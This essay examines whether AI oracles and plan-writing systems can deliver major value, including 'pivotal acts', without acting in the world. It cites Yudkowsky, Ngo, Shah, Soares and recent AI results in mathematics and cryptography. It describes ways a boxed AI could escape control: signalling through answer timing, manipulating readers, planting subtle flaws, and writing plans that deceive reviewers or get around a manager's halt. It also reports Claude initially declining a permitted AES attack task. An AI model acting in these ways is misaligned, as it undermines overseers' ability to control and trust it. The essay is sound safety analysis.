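Amodei's forecast requires somebody to do a great deal of laboratory work, but it leaves open whether the AI system has to do that work itself, let alone do it in ways that nobody expected. He says that the virtual biologist could run experiments either by controlling laboratory robots or by "simply telling humans which experiments to run". An instruction about what to try next is an answer, so the need for laboratory work doesn't by itself show that answers are not enough.

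Amodei also observes that people generally use medicines once developers have proved that they work, whereas social obstacles hold back many other technologies. The premise that people can apply the answers is therefore probably weaker in fields such as housing, where a builder with a cheaper way to build flats still needs a permit.

### Weak links and ordinary jobs

Economists have a more general version of the drug calculation. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines gradually take over more of the tasks involved in producing goods and ideas. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, the slowest tasks are weak links that limit total output. When it is one half, the formula for output has the same form as Amdahl's law.

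In their model, automation accelerates growth, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. They calibrated the model on historical evidence, so these figures will be too low if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did. Even then, any tasks left would still be bottlenecks.

Erdil and Barnett find similar bottlenecks in research. Of the 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, such as writing grant applications. The other eight include preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. An AI system that could do the whole job could probably do most other jobs too, and the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. They conclude that most of the value of AI will come from doing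 ordinary work throughout the economy.

### Acting to get better answers

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, makes a different objection, that even someone who wants only answers should prefer an agent, because an agent can choose the data it learns from.

Suppose the company's chemists want to know at what temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, the iron-nickel compound breaks down. A system given results at random temperatures would need on the order of 1,000 of them to find the threshold to within about a degree. A system that chooses the temperatures can start at 500, go to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. It needs only ten experiments, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, choosing the examples can reduce the number needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

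Branwen adds that an agent can always choose only to answer, so with enough data to learn when acting is useless, it should never do worse than a tool. Waiting for people also limits a system's speed. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

The argument about data is correct, and closed-loop laboratories depend on it. But choosing 500 degrees is hardly a novel means of acting. The chemists may not know which temperature comes next, but they know it will be within the furnace's range, and one of them could set it by hand. Doing this for ten experiments would hardly slow the work. Working by hand would have been hopeless for GPT-5's tens of thousands of mixtures, but those also used only ingredients from a list.

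Branwen's point does create pressure to lengthen the list, because a system can learn more when it can control more of its surroundings. A chemist who has watched ten good experiments may well be tempted to give the system access to the purchasing account too.

### Action without novel action

These objections show that much of the value of AI requires action, but not that the action must be novel. A machine that fills 10,000 prescriptions a day acts constantly, and the pharmacist doesn't want it to do anything original.

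The same is true of many of the jobs that Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over. A firm that automates its invoices wants each one handled much like the last. Even in their list for medical scientists, the task with the highest importance score is following strict safety procedures when handling toxic materials. That takes physical work, care and judgment, and an inventive approach would be a defect. So even if they are right that answers provide only a minority of the value, most of the rest might still come from systems that act in familiar ways.

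Ordinary jobs involve improvisation. An office assistant who finds the usual courier closed will call another one, and no manual lists every such case. A manager who had never considered that situation would still recognise the call as the kind of thing assistants do. By contrast, bidding at a bankruptcy auction isn't the kind of thing a catalyst researcher does. A system can be useful in a job that requires improvisation if its overseers can foresee the kinds of action it will take, even when they can't foresee each one.

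Familiar actions can still do great harm when done quickly. Trading programs mostly place and cancel orders, yet in 2012 faulty software at the firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour by placing ordinary orders.

### Tasks that need both

Some tasks do need novel action as well as novel answers. These tend to be tasks where the usual responses fail and there is no time to ask anyone. For example, radio signals between Earth and a probe in the ocean beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa would take more than half an hour each way. If something unexpected drifted past, the probe would have to hypothesize what it was and improvise a way to sample it before it was gone.

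A problem can be far away and still need only an answer. When NASA's rover Opportunity got stuck in a sand ripple on Mars in 2005, engineers spent weeks rehearsing with a test rover on Earth before they drove it out. The problem wasn't changing in the meantime, so an answer worked out by people was good enough.

Opponents who adapt are a more common reason for a system to need new ways of acting. An intruder in a hospital's network may use a method that nobody has seen before, and the defending system has seconds to work out what is happening. Often it can respond in a familiar way, such as by disconnecting the infected computer. But if that computer controls the ventilators, disconnecting it could kill patients, and the system may have to find another response. In war and commercial negotiation too, an opponent can exploit a player whose every move is predictable. These tasks are probably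 a small part of the economy, but people doing them are under strong pressure to let a system do whatever works.

The way someone sets a goal can also make a task involve novel action. In the invented drug programme, a company that wants to halve the testing time could ask its system for a more effective drug and test it in the usual way. Or it could put the system in charge of the trial and reward it for finishing in two and a half years. The system might then find a more effective drug, but it might also recruit unusually healthy patients or switch to a measurement that improves quickly whether or not the patients get better.

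## Whether answers alone could be pivotal

Some writers on AI safety care less about the average task than about ending the danger from uncontrolled AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for an achievement that would end this danger or postpone it for a long time. If novel answers can't bring about a pivotal act, somebody may eventually have to trust a system that acts in the world, however valuable answers are for other tasks.

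Yudkowsky calls an event pivotal if it will still make a large positive difference a billion years from now. The wiki page *Pivotal act* gives an extreme example, in which people build tiny self-replicating machines and use them only to melt every GPU, the kind of chip that trains AI. In a milder example of Yudkowsky's, an AI system scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so they could do a century of research in under four days. They might still fail to make advanced AI safe, but Yudkowsky counts the event as pivotal because they would no longer be racing everyone else.

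He deliberately keeps the definition strict. With a long enough chain of reasoning, almost anything useful can be said to help with AI safety. Google Maps, for instance, shortens safety researchers' commutes. If contributions like that counted, people could apply the word "pivotal" to whatever they already wanted to work on.

### The provability oracle

In a dialogue between Alice and Bob, Yudkowsky explored whether an oracle could meet this standard. Alice wants to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob compares it with a genie, an AI that carries out commands. A genie with advanced nanotechnology could protect the world from other AIs. An oracle might do the same by writing the code for a genie, but then it would be no easier to build safely than the genie itself. Alice therefore has to show that her oracle is much safer and still useful, and she starts adding restrictions.

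| Alice's restriction | What Bob still worries about |
|---|---|
| It only answers questions | Its builders may get its goals wrong |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link | Currents in its transistors also give off radio waves |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing of its hardware | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
| Nobody tells it about people | It may work out a great deal from its own code |
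| It answers in a few bits | It can signal through the timing of its answers |
| It answers at a fixed time, and only says which of two policies is better | Its choice could steer the future toward a hostile AI |
| It outputs only proofs of predetermined theorems, to a checker | Nothing, but it is now useless |

The last version is the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. People choose a statement in advance, the oracle outputs a proof, and the checker returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. People see only the 1 or the 0, and thermite then destroys the checker.

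This improves on the two-policy version more than it appears to. A system that recommends a policy may be lying, but it can't get a 1 for a statement that has no proof, as long as the checker works. It can still withhold proofs, so if it could prove 20 of the theorems on a list, it could produce any of about a million patterns of 1s and 0s by choosing which ones to prove. People would therefore be wise to draw no conclusions from a 0.

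Bob agrees that this system might work. But when Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, he asks how that would save the world. Alice says it could advance mathematics in general, and Bob replies that this is one more contribution to a big pool. She protests that it could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob answers with the example of his own workplace, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky criticised under its earlier name. He estimates that if such an oracle had been available from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but the institute's own work would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. He says its researchers spend most of their time thinking of theorems, and have hardly ever had an exact statement they wanted to prove and couldn't settle within days.

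Alice then asks whether the oracle could also suggest theorems. Bob objects that this would again give the oracle a rich output. If it outlines a framework for building AI and proves something about that framework, the framework may contain a hidden flaw that lets the system take over.

Bob's argument has three premises: safety requires a narrow output, a pivotal result requires a rich one, and in the research that matters, the hard part is thinking of the theorem. AI systems have since produced enough results to test all three.

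### What the Riemann proof changed

Alice got her proof in November 2026, in much the form she had imagined. Other people had written the statement in advance, and computers checked a proof that nobody had read. Outside mathematics the proof has changed very little, probably more because people who needed the hypothesis had mostly been assuming it already than because the proof is only two weeks old.

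Prime numbers are a good example. Much of the encryption on the internet needs large primes, and software usually finds them by testing each candidate with random numbers called bases. A number that isn't prime survives each test with a probability of at most one in four, so after 40 tests the chance of a mistake is below one in a trillion trillion. The generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's release also proves, gives a version of the test that is never wrong. It tries every base up to

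2 (ln n)²,

where n is the candidate and ln is the natural logarithm. For a prime of 1,024 bits that means about a million bases instead of 40. Nobody is going to do 25,000 times as much work to remove an error that will never happen.

Bob was right about this theorem, then, though partly for a reason he doesn't give. Economists define the value of information to a decision-maker as

value = E[max_d u(d, x)] − max_d E[u(d, x)],

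where d is a decision, x is the truth of the matter, and u is how well d turns out if x is true. The first term is the average result when people learn x before they decide, and the second is the best average they can get without knowing it. If the same decision is best whatever x turns out to be, the value is zero.

The proof's methods may still turn out to matter. Mathematicians can study the real proof for as long as they like, whereas Alice's design would have destroyed the methods along with the proof. The proof is also evidence of what AI can do. On December 2, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, published a joint statement in which three US agencies warned that models able to solve unsolved mathematical problems have real implications for the systems that keep communications secret.

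### Answers that changed what institutions do

Cryptography relies on guesses about which mathematical problems are hard, so an answer can show that people have been relying on a false guess. This happened in July 2026 to HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer show that a message came from the holder of a secret key. HAWK was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contest for schemes that would resist quantum computers. The conference slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) list its attractions as fast signing and checking, short signatures of 555 bytes, and no need for floating-point arithmetic.

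HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break it, an attacker has to find the hidden rotation that lines up two copies of the lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find an unusual symmetry of such a lattice would have an attack, but they didn't know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found one. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice expert. Several copies of the model worked in a sandbox with mathematical software and published papers, and one of them found out how to use the key idea, which another copy dismissed as infeasible.

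The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would now need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes many of its attractions. Its designers had known of the attack since June. NIST lists the scheme as withdrawn by the team that submitted it, which withdrew it on July 29, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

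Bob's argument fits this case badly. Nobody had to think of the theorem, because designers who publish a signature scheme also publish the question of whether anyone can recover the key with less work than they claim. The answer could also have come through a very narrow output. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that a full attack is extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A sealed machine could have tried the attack on a hundred fresh HAWK-256 keys, reported a 1 and deleted the code. The designers would have wanted to know more, but they would probably have withdrawn the scheme anyway.

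A later announcement came close to this. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government, but they did not publicly name the algorithms or publish their methods, so most people learned little more than one bit of information. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's newer, post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Even so, they now plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, a step that had been several years away.

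On December 2, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography, according to the news report *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, backed the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

The AI systems' answers sped up a move to quantum-resistant encryption that was already planned, and that worries about quantum computers would have forced eventually. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in the year had already moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and that Google had set itself a deadline of 2029. The plan existed because NIST had spent years preparing replacements for the old algorithms. Without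 those replacements, the news that some algorithms were weak would have alarmed people more than it moved them to act.

There is some doubt about the replacements too. Otto also reports that, in the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run, although the research does not break either standard in practice. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in them.

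None of this is pivotal. Once the migration is finished, people will be about as secure as they thought they were before, and companies will still be building more powerful AI. But a narrow answer to a question fixed in advance can evidently get governments to act within days or months, so Bob was too quick to call such answers useless.

### Proofs that a system is safe

The most direct reply to Bob is that some predetermined theorems would matter far more than the Riemann hypothesis. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want theorems about the machines that people depend on. Their building block is proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula proposed in 1998. A program P arrives with a formal proof π that running it will satisfy a specification S, and the computer follows the rule

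run P only if π is a valid proof that P satisfies S.

People write S, with help from AI, and AI systems find P and π. Hardware built to the same standard could not run anything else. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the rule to chip factories, DNA synthesis machines and drones. A terrorist group trying to release a deadly virus would then fail at every stage. The AI system would not output the virus's design without a proof that it was safe for people, the synthesis machine would not make its DNA, and the drones would not fly.

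This plan casts doubt on Bob's premise that safety requires a narrow output. P can be a million lines long, and people can still rely on it in every respect S covers, even if a hostile system wrote it. Finding proofs has also become much easier since 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that AI still lacked some of the capabilities their plan needed.

The difficulty now is mostly writing S. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but an intruder who has bought a password from an employee has valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A formal proof that no missile could launch without the code would have been correct, but it would not have stopped someone who guessed the code. Writing S for the DNA machine is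 harder still, because S would have to define in logic every sequence that could hurt people, and biologists have no such definition.

A proof about hardware also concerns a model of the hardware. Someone writing a specification for Layzell's oscillator probably wouldn't have thought to mention the PCs nearby. Some of the devices in the plan would rely on cryptographic signatures, so the guarantee would depend on the assumption that a particular mathematical problem is hard. The December announcement is a reminder that such assumptions can fail.

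Even with a perfect specification, the proofs would have no effect until people used them. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global industry standard enforced on all sufficiently powerful hardware, which would require agreement from chip makers and governments everywhere. That agreement would be enormously hard to get, but the plan wouldn't require novel means, because governments already know how to write standards and inspect factories. If it worked, it would be a pivotal act in which AI supplied the answers and people did the rest in familiar ways.

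### STEM AI and the list of twenty uses

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described another way to make a rich output safer, which he called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal computation, to check that the system wasn't representing anything outside its sandbox. Such a system could display a thousand-page design, but it would have little information about its readers and so would be much less able to trick them.

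A STEM AI's best route to a pivotal result may be copying the fifty researchers, since scanning and running a brain is largely an engineering problem. In Yudkowsky's version, the system also can't model human minds in much detail, but it builds the machines itself. A STEM AI would only provide the plans. People would have to build an unfamiliar machine from them and test it on somebody, which could take years.

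It may also be hard to keep knowledge of people out of the system. As Bob points out, an AI can learn a lot from its own code, and scientific papers are full of traces of the people who wrote them. The recent results in mathematics and cryptography came from general-purpose models trained on an enormous amount of human writing. A developer who gave up that training data would probably fall behind.

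A forum post, *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, proposes 20 uses for an oracle that is easier to use than Alice's. It accepts a problem stated about as precisely as a mathematics olympiad question, translates it into formal logic, and returns a proof with a readable summary. People could also ask it to find an object with a given property. The proposed uses include designing the best possible chip for a task, writing programs whose effects are limited in space and time, and settling whether God exists. The post also addresses the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend. It defines an AI as aligned if a simulation of everyone now alive, with unlimited time to study the world the AI had created, would agree that it is.

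Most of the commenters were unimpressed, and several objected that nobody could state most of these problems formally. One noted that researchers had spent years trying to specify even the diamond problem, which is roughly how to get an AI to make diamonds and nothing else. This commenter thought a system that could write the specification would be much more than a theorem prover. Another doubted the definition of alignment, because an AI might create a world that merely looks good to those who study it. The post's author conceded that only two or three of the uses were practical in the near future. One commenter thought a provably helpful, harmless and honest chatbot would be the easiest to formalise, while the author would have guessed the Collatz conjecture.

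The exchange supports Bob's premise that the hard part is thinking of the theorem. The strongest candidate is a proof that some encryption scheme resists quantum computers, because cryptographers could already write down a suitable statement. If the scheme were of the kind websites use, NIST would have a proof of its security instead of just confidence in it. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, perhaps the most famous open problem in computer science, so it would be very hard to find. It would make communications permanently safer, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

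### Alignment research as the answer

The most useful thing to ask an AI for may be a solution to the alignment problem. Richard Ngo, who debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 2021, thought this kind of research might need little agency. *Pivotal act*, which cites that debate, counts it as pivotal if an AI makes progress on alignment faster than people can. It excludes dramatic progress in proving theorems if nobody explains the results, because it is unclear what people would do with them.

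The best evidence in Ngo's favour is from August 2026. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

That is impressive, but people had already identified the failures and could measure them, so the agents began with something like a theorem already chosen for them to prove. The systems were also agents, so the result shows that the action involved in alignment research can be fairly tame, at least when the subject is a small model, but not that the research can do without action.

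Choosing what to work on seems to be harder. In *TASTE*, also from August, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Flipping a coin for each pair would do at least that well about one time in 25. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and a third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Models had become much better at mathematics in the meantime, so skill at proving theorems evidently doesn't produce good judgment about research.

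If people agree with the experts only about three times in four, the labels are an unreliable standard, and some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

Somebody then has to check the research. While working on HAWK, Anthropic also asked Claude to attack AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, in a version weakened from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. Claude at first declined, saying that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. After some encouragement, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack needs the encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ messages, so nobody can run it to see whether it works. Anthropic reports that Claude took a week to find the method, and that two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

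Those researchers had no reason to suspect a trick. A proposal for aligning a very powerful system would be harder to check, since the only complete test is to build the system, and a deliberate flaw could be subtle. Bob's worry about smuggled flaws therefore applies most to the answers that would be most valuable. If the proposal is for a safe agent, Alice's oracle has also written the code for a genie, as Bob said it would have to.

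### Whether there has to be a single act

Many people who share Yudkowsky's concern reject the idea that one act must settle everything. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through many separate acts. This would take more coordination than a single act, but it may be more practical and require less extreme risks. *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a comment on LessWrong, objects to the term "pivotal act" because it nudges people toward heroic actions, and complex systems mostly don't become safer that way.

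The move to post-quantum cryptography is a good example of such a process. NIST ran contests for years, cryptographers attacked each other's schemes, and governments and companies set their own deadlines. AI systems contributed a few answers, and the move did not require a pivotal act such as melting GPUs.

In his reply, Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are catastrophic ones. Dealing a little more slowly, or swapping a few of the other cards, doesn't change the game, which continues until an ace turns up or something stops it.

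Some invented numbers show what each side gets right. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% a year. The chance of getting through 30 years is then 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. A contribution that cuts the yearly risk by a hundredth, to 4.95%, barely changes this. But a hundred such contributions, each cutting the remaining risk by a hundredth, bring the yearly risk down to about 1.8% and raise the 30-year chance to 57%, without any single large act. Over a century, though, the chance of survival is still only about 16%, because a small risk repeated every year adds up. The yearly risk therefore has to keep falling toward zero, whether through one act or many.

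Cryptography may be a misleading model for that last part. A bank that switches to better encryption makes its own data safer even if its rivals do nothing, but a company that builds its AI carefully is still at risk from a rival that doesn't. Answers can make careful work cheaper and help people find the dangers, but they can't force every company to follow the advice.

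## Whether a plan is only an answer

A plan with two hundred steps, like a suggested bid at an auction, is only advice until someone acts on it. A company that is nervous about giving a system a purchasing account might therefore have it write plans for people to carry out. But a plan describes means of acting, and if nobody foresaw one of those means, it is just as new when the company's staff use it.

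In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued over this arrangement in two long online sessions moderated by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to describe anything he said there as his main argument, because he had chosen his points to answer Ngo's questions. One of those points was that taking away a machine's ability to act directly in the world does very little to make its plans safe.

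### From a hard goal to a dangerous plan

Ngo and Yudkowsky were mostly discussing pivotal acts, but the argument applies to anything that people have tried and failed to do. If a short list of obvious steps were enough, somebody would already have taken them, so a hard goal needs a powerful plan. Yudkowsky remarked that he could easily write a program that safely outputs a plan for saving the world, because it could just print an instruction telling Ngo to save it. Such a program is safe because it does none of the planning. Soares added that GPT-3, a language model of the time, could not produce a very detailed plan. He said that if somebody forced a big language model to write one, some of the actions would be impossible and others would undo each other.

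A planner finds powerful plans by searching over consequences and ways around obstacles. Yudkowsky calls this consequentialism, meaning choosing actions for what they will bring about, not the moral theory of the same name. Ngo asked whether a planner could pick plans the way the visual cortex recognises objects, without pursuing anything. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is a path through time to some outcome, whatever produced it. He suggested imagining a faulty time machine that has no thoughts or wants, but emits whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips later. If killing its builders would lead to more paperclips, its outputs will tend to kill them.

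Such a search can favour harmful plans no matter who carries them out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue based on a real conversation between its writer and the researcher John Wentworth, describes a hypothetical list of all possible plans to cure cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything, and most ways of acquiring them harm somebody. Acceptable plans are rare because they must meet many conditions at once. Suppose there are ten unstated conditions, and an effective plan has an even chance of meeting each one independently. Then only one effective plan in 1,024 is acceptable.

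Yudkowsky concluded that it makes little difference who acts on the output. If a superintelligent system designs a microscopic machine, the DNA sequence for it has the same effects whether the system sends it straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email. Soares expected readers to object that describing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that the two differ, but said one line of code would turn the describer into an executor. A scaffold is more or less that line of code. He allowed that a planner built to consider only hypothetical situations might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous".

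### Three plans for a cheaper catalyst

Suppose the catalyst company wants to halve its catalyst bill within a year and asks a planner that has no email account or money. The planner returns three plans, each with its predicted chance of success.

| Plan | Predicted success | Can reviewers follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Play two platinum suppliers off against each other | 0.60 | Yes |
| Phase in the iron-nickel compound, one reactor at a time | 0.75 | Yes |
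| Carry out 212 steps, including small orders with 11 dealers on set dates, a warehouse lease in Rotterdam and two technical articles | 0.97 | No |

As far as the staff can tell, each of the 212 steps is legal and cheap, but nobody can explain why together they lower the bill. The steps may exploit a harmless quirk in how dealers set prices, or they may push a supplier into bankruptcy so that its stock goes to auction.

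Let p(x) be the predicted chance of success if somebody carries out plan x. A planner that ranks by predicted success outputs

x* = argmax_x p(x),

which is the 212-step plan. Nothing in the formula depends on who does the work, so the planner makes the same choice for the company's staff as it would for a machine with a purchasing account. If reviewers instead strike out every plan that they don't both understand and approve, and take the best of what is left, they get the iron-nickel plan. This costs them 22 percentage points of predicted success, assuming the predictions are right.

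The executor can matter if it makes mistakes. Suppose the staff get each step wrong with probability 0.005 and a single mistake ruins the plan. The probability that they complete all 212 steps correctly is only about 0.35, so the plan's chance of success falls to about 0.34. A planner that accounted for this would either drop the plan or look for a version that recovers from mistakes.

Soares argued that a plan that can reliably reach a distant goal is likely to contain many such corrections. He imagined a start-up plan that succeeds almost every time, whoever follows it. It would need general methods for dealing with competitors, perhaps including ways to find and exploit their psychological weak points. He compared a plan like this to a laser that refocuses in fog and redirects itself when it meets a mirror. A plan that is good at getting around obstacles may also get around a manager who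 tries to halt the project halfway.

### A reader can refuse

People can refuse to carry out a written plan, whereas nobody could refuse the auction purchase because nobody knew about it until it was over. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made this point in a follow-up discussion with Yudkowsky in November 2021. Shah argued that a written plan can cause a catastrophe only if it is so complicated that the people executing it don't realise where it is leading. He thought there was a reasonable chance that this protection would hold until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky replied that a plan powerful enough to save the world when humans carry it out would be about as dangerous as if a machine carried it out, and that plans too weak to do much were no more useful than a rock.

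The catalyst reviewers are protected as long as they never carry out a plan they can't understand. That rule would be hard to keep when a plan has a predicted success of 0.97, especially if a competitor has no such rule.

Some harmful plans are also easy to read. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagines asking an oracle for the surest way to beat a grandmaster at chess. The oracle advises asking him how his trip to Madrid went. A reviewer would see only small talk, but the grandmaster realises somebody knows about his affair and tries to lose as gracefully as he can. The dialogue itself raises a more practical problem, that people might have to read many plans before they reach an acceptable one. If only one effective plan in 1,024 is acceptable, they would read about a thousand on average.

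Training the planner on reviewers' decisions could make this worse. Ngo, asked to predict Yudkowsky's view, said that feedback on plans may teach a system to produce plans that get good feedback rather than good plans. Suppose the planner adds a false but plausible explanation to the 212 steps, and reviewers believe it nine times out of ten. If the search maximises the chance that reviewers approve a plan and it then works, this version scores 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.87. That beats the iron-nickel plan even if reviewers are certain to approve that one. The planner has become the mixed case, a system that selects text partly for its effect on readers. This is one reason for the interest in predictors that aren't selected for the consequences of their outputs.

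Shah also asked what exactly made the plan dangerous. He asked whether Yudkowsky or Soares, if they were much more intelligent, would be unable to write a plan for helping an alien civilisation that left the aliens free to correct it. Soares said he would be able to but wouldn't want to. Shah inferred that the danger requires a badly motivated planner. Soares agreed that most of the problem would be solved if somebody had a powerful planner that produced only correctable plans, but he thought building one was the hard part.

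After this exchange, Shah changed how he understood the claim that the plan itself is dangerous. He had taken it to mean that any plan capable of such large effects was dangerous, wherever it came from, which seemed obviously false if the planner meant well. He now took it to mean that reading a plan from a superintelligent system with bad goals does not make people any safer, because the system would have chosen a plan that convinced them.

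The narrower claim is easier to defend, and it implies that the 212-step plan may be benign. To find out whether it is, the company would need to know how the planner chooses, because it can't tell by reading the steps.

### Whether understanding can outrun agency

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo accepted that aligning an arbitrarily capable system looked very difficult. But he thought AI might become far better than people at understanding the world before it became good at pursuing large goals over long periods. People could then use it for research, including research on how to make later systems safe.

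His reason was that human brains developed under unusual conditions. They evolved in bodies that had to survive all day, and in societies that rewarded people who gained power. Each person also had to relearn nearly everything their parents knew, because so little knowledge fits into a genome. Evolution did hardly anything to make brains good at science. A system that learns mainly from mathematics and scientific questions might therefore be brilliant at interpreting experiments but forget what it was doing if left to run for a month.

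Yudkowsky thought the abilities were too closely related for this. He argued that a system trained to drive red cars very well would, by default, also be able to drive blue ones. Natural selection favoured humans who could chip flint and outwit each other, and the same brains turned out to be able to build nuclear power stations, an ability it had never selected for. He thought a designer who understood minds well enough could build a system that drove red cars well and blue cars badly, but he expected somebody to build the easier and more dangerous system first.

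Ngo then asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in a system able to design microscopic machines. Ngo also suggested letting the system output only a short, general description. This helps, since a plan like "phase in the compound, one reactor at a time" has little room for hidden steps. But the company would then have to work out the details, which may be the hard part of the problem.

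In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo, evidently the commenter, replaced the cure for cancer in the argument with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, since programs that win at chess are not dangerous, and Ngo was willing to grant that it works for the galaxy. He wanted to know where in between it starts to work, and why there. Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. By that standard, proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a company is hard and requires extensive interaction with the world.

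Ngo guessed that the argument fails for the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude's proof in November 2026 supports his guess. He had also observed that humans dominated the planet before they could prove the hypothesis. AI has proved it without dominating the planet, so AI need not gain the two abilities in the order humans did. The proof is weaker evidence about companies and cancer. Yudkowsky had allowed in 2021 that a fairly shallow system might prove a famous conjecture by using an enormous memory and a deep search to make up for its lack of understanding.

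### Obstacles that nobody foresaw

Most science is less isolated than number theory. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, consider projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. The systems they discuss would make such research about 30 times as fast, and would therefore do about 97% of the work.

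They call these projects outcome-oriented, because people can describe the result they want but not the steps that lead to it. A detailed recipe tells a cook what to do, while "bake a cake" leaves the cook to work it out. Barnett and Gillen express the difference using mutual information, MI, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. An outcome goal satisfies

MI(early actions; g | future state) ≤ ε,

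and a constraint satisfies

MI(future state; c | early actions and states) ≤ ε.

Here g is whether the system met the goal, c is whether it kept to the constraint, and ε is a small number. If the goal is to halve the catalyst bill, next year's accounts are enough to show whether the company succeeded. If the constraint is that a manager must sign every purchase, the purchasing records show whether the company kept to it, and the accounts don't help.

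Barnett and Gillen argue that a system that is good at outcome goals has to find its means as it goes, because the obstacles are new and varied. Someone designing a fusion rocket may test a batch of steel, find it inadequate, and need to renegotiate with the supplier or switch to another. Nobody can prepare for every such case, since a project with 20 stages that can each turn out in three ways has about 3.5 billion possible histories. A system that waits to see how each stage turns out has only 20 problems to solve.

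People can't read the whole plan before a project like this starts, because no complete plan exists. The company can approve phasing in the iron-nickel compound, but the approved plan won't cover what to do if the compound crumbles in the second reactor. People can stop at that point and ask for a new plan. Soares regarded this kind of joint replanning as just another plan, with the same dangerous property if it works. He may be right, but replanning gives people a decision to make at every obstacle, which they don't get if they approve 212 steps at the start.

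Barnett and Gillen explicitly allow for constraints on the means such a system would use, but they worry that simple constraints are easy to get around. A system forbidden to state falsehoods can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell them. A more robust rule, such as a ban on manipulating people, usually has to refer to outcomes, for instance whether someone's beliefs became less accurate after the conversation.

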